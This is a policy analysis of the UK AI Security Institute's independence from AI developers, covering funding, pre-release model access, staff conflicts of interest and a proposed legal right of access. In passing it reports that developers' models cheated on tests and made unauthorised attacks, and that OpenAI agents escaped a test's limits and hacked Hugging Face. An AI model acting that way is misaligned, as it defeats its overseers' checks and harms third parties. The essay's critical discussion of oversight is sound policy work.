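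Lundh and colleagues did not find that the sponsored studies had weaker methods by the usual measures, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. The sponsored studies were better at keeping people from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias may come from decisions that these measures miss, such as a company's choice to compare its new drug with too low a dose of an older one in an otherwise excellent trial.

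We cannot infer from these numbers how much bias to expect in AI research. Drug companies usually sponsor trials of their own products and often design them, whereas OpenAI pays into a fund that AISI runs, mostly for projects that do not test OpenAI's models. A drug trial's result is also clearly good or bad for the sponsor, which is usually not true of a theorem about debate. Companies may also sponsor trials only of their most promising drugs, which would explain part of the difference without any bias. The comparison would be much closer if a company paid AISI to test that company's safeguards. Still, the drug studies are a good reason to examine how a fund chooses its questions as well as the quality of the work.

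Expert review and conflict-of-interest rules give the Alignment Project some protection from funders' influence, but funders may still add their own scoring or limits on publication. Outsiders could check for a pattern of influence if AISI published which funder supported each project and on what terms.

Supporters can reply that the research would be smaller and less well informed without the companies. OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects of average size, and credits let academics run experiments that their universities could not afford. This argument is stronger for credits than for cash. AISI's new £120 million is about 21 times OpenAI's contribution, so the government could replace the cash, but it could not replace the companies' models as easily.

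### Access to models

MPs were worried about AISI's reliance on voluntary access even before the recent disputes. In 2024 Computer Weekly reported that a Commons committee was concerned by claims that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, although developers had agreed to allow this. City AM also wrote that AISI's tests were limited by its lack of direct access to models' weights and training data.

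The clearest evidence comes from September 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House asked the leading developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. Its pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted only four days, so a 17-day delay could easily take up all the time available for a test of that kind.

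Dependence on access could also affect what AISI publishes, even if no company ever makes a threat. Suppose AISI has a finding that would embarrass a developer. Say that publishing it is worth 1 point to the public, while keeping access to that developer's future models is worth 10. If there is a 15% chance that the developer would respond by withdrawing access, the expected cost of publishing is

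0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points

so AISI would do better to keep quiet. If a law cut the chance to 2%, the expected cost would be only 0.2 points, and AISI should publish.

The public record suggests that this pressure has not been overwhelming. AISI published its findings on cheating and unauthorised attacks by leading developers' models, which a more timid tester might have withheld. However, nobody outside AISI knows what it chose not to publish.

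AISI has a few safeguards for its independence. Google DeepMind's agreement with the government states that taking part will not affect the company's bids for public contracts. AISI also works with several developers, so one company acting alone could not cut it off from all the strongest models. It can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission.

Open-weight models also give a rough measure of how much less researchers would know without company access. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a gap of four to seven months would mean that the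 best open models can handle tasks roughly 36% to 55% as long as the best closed models can.

Access only to older models would often be enough for studying how neural networks learn, but it leaves a serious gap for a government that wants to know what a new model could do to a hospital's computers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which testers limited to older models would probably have missed. The argument for working with companies is therefore strong for evaluation but weaker for much of the theoretical research that the Alignment Project funds.

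### Staff who move between companies and government

An official who hopes to work for an AI company may treat it leniently. Someone who has just left one may share its assumptions without noticing, and either could pass on confidential information. AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although there is no public evidence that any of them has favoured a former employer.

MPs' main concern in 2026 was about ARIA. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair and a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford had accepted what Onwurah called a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as ARIA's chair. She described this as "a clear conflict of interest" because ARIA spends public money on research that often involves AI.

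Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how it would protect commercially valuable information that ARIA learns from the teams it funds. She also asked whether any conflict of interest would be too serious to manage through *recusal*, where the person stays out of decisions affecting their other employer.

Recusal works fairly well for a single grant, but it is harder to apply to someone who oversees an entire agency, since many of ARIA's decisions affect AI companies indirectly. In 2025, before Clifford's appointment, ARIA decided not to pay for its own proof-writing models because companies would probably build them anyway. A chair who worked for one of those companies might have to stay out of a discussion like that, and out of most others about the programme's future.

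Government rules can delay or restrict the jobs that ordinary civil servants take when they leave. Very few people know how to test a frontier model, many of them learned by working for a developer, and AISI pays less than the companies do. If much stricter rules kept them out of industry jobs for years after leaving AISI, fewer of them would join, and its tests would probably get worse. This is a good reason to let engineers move fairly freely after a short break and with their interests on record, but a much weaker argument for letting somebody hold senior posts in government and industry at the same time.

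### A legal right of access

On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, led by Liam Byrne, proposed much stronger powers. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI but finds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, reports of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, of independent checks on safety claims, of mandatory incident reports and of a power to stop a release.

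The government had already agreed, in an earlier reply to MPs, to give AISI a basis in law and to consult on binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that a planned bill would also make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. By November 2026, Britain still had no law specifically on the safety of frontier AI.

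The main argument for a legal right to test is that companies could no longer refuse tests when they expected bad results. AISI would also have less reason to worry about offending developers, and all developers would face the same rules. The case became more urgent in July, when OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. In September, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. A cyber security bill the government plans to pass would require essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Byrne's committee found no comparable duty on AI developers to report incidents.

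Some companies support compulsory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release, in addition to tests by the developer and qualified outside assessors. Microsoft can afford this more easily than a small competitor could, so its support is partly in its own interest. But its support makes it harder to argue that compulsory testing would be unworkable for the industry.

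The best objection is that Britain has limited power over the companies concerned. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, as Byrne's committee acknowledges. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a developer might then release the model later in Britain than elsewhere, or not at all. A law might not have prevented the September interruption either, because an American company would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a request from the White House.

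A legal duty could also make companies less cooperative. Today a developer may give AISI an early version of a model, turn off the safeguards and lend engineers. A company that is only complying with the law may send the finished model on the last permitted day and involve its lawyers. AISI's joint research with Google DeepMind depends on trust that would be harder to keep if AISI could punish the company.

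Ministers have so far preferred a lighter approach. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister now responsible for AI explains that AISI's role is to build up evidence for the government (Narayan, 2026). Narayan thinks most AI systems should be regulated when somebody uses them for a particular purpose, for example by the medical regulator if a hospital uses one to read scans. This makes sense for a tool with a single use, but is less convincing for a model that can break into computer networks, because the harm may come from users whom no regulator supervises.

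A legal right of access could leave AISI worse off than today's voluntary agreements do if it did not guarantee a minimum testing time, computing power and a version of the model without safeguards. Time and computing matter because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours, so AISI could have completed only about six such runs in four days if it had run them one after another. It had to run some at the same time to complete 12.

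The law would also have to set when the right begins. If the right covered only models that a company was about to release, it would miss a model the company kept to itself and used to build the next one. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about this situation. Byrne's committee lists weak controls on the internal use of models among its ten gaps, but inspecting a company's internal work would be much more intrusive than testing a product before it goes on sale.

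A sensible compromise would guarantee a basic level of access in law and leave deeper cooperation to agreements. Companies would still have a reason to offer more than the minimum, since they get useful advice from the tests. This would not settle the dispute over British and American authority, which would probably need an agreement between the two governments.

### Other ways to make AISI less dependent

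Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest it help build a British assurance industry of companies that check whether AI systems are safe and work as claimed. AISI could provide its Inspect software and help set the requirements, and the national accreditation body could certify firms that meet them. Developers would find it harder to shut out several testers than one. But if developers paid the testers, the funding problem would be more direct than in the Alignment Project, because each firm would be judging its own customer's product.

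They also suggest that AISI work with ARIA on neglected research, such as ways to identify an AI agent and trace what it has done. But they argue that AISI should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce and should do work that nobody else can. This is a fair criticism of the Alignment Project, in which AISI's researchers spent weeks helping applicants improve their proposals. UKRI or ARIA could run the competitions instead, but neither has as many people who know which alignment problems matter most, so they would probably still need AISI's help.

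AISI could be independent of companies and still depend on ministers. It published its November letter because the Prime Minister asked it to, and a different prime minister might have kept the letter private, much as American officials reportedly paused the US center's reports. If AISI operated at arm's length from government, it could have its own right to publish.

If AISI were given legal powers over companies, it would also have to answer to Parliament more readily than it has so far. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet his committee. It then offered a date when MPs would be away.
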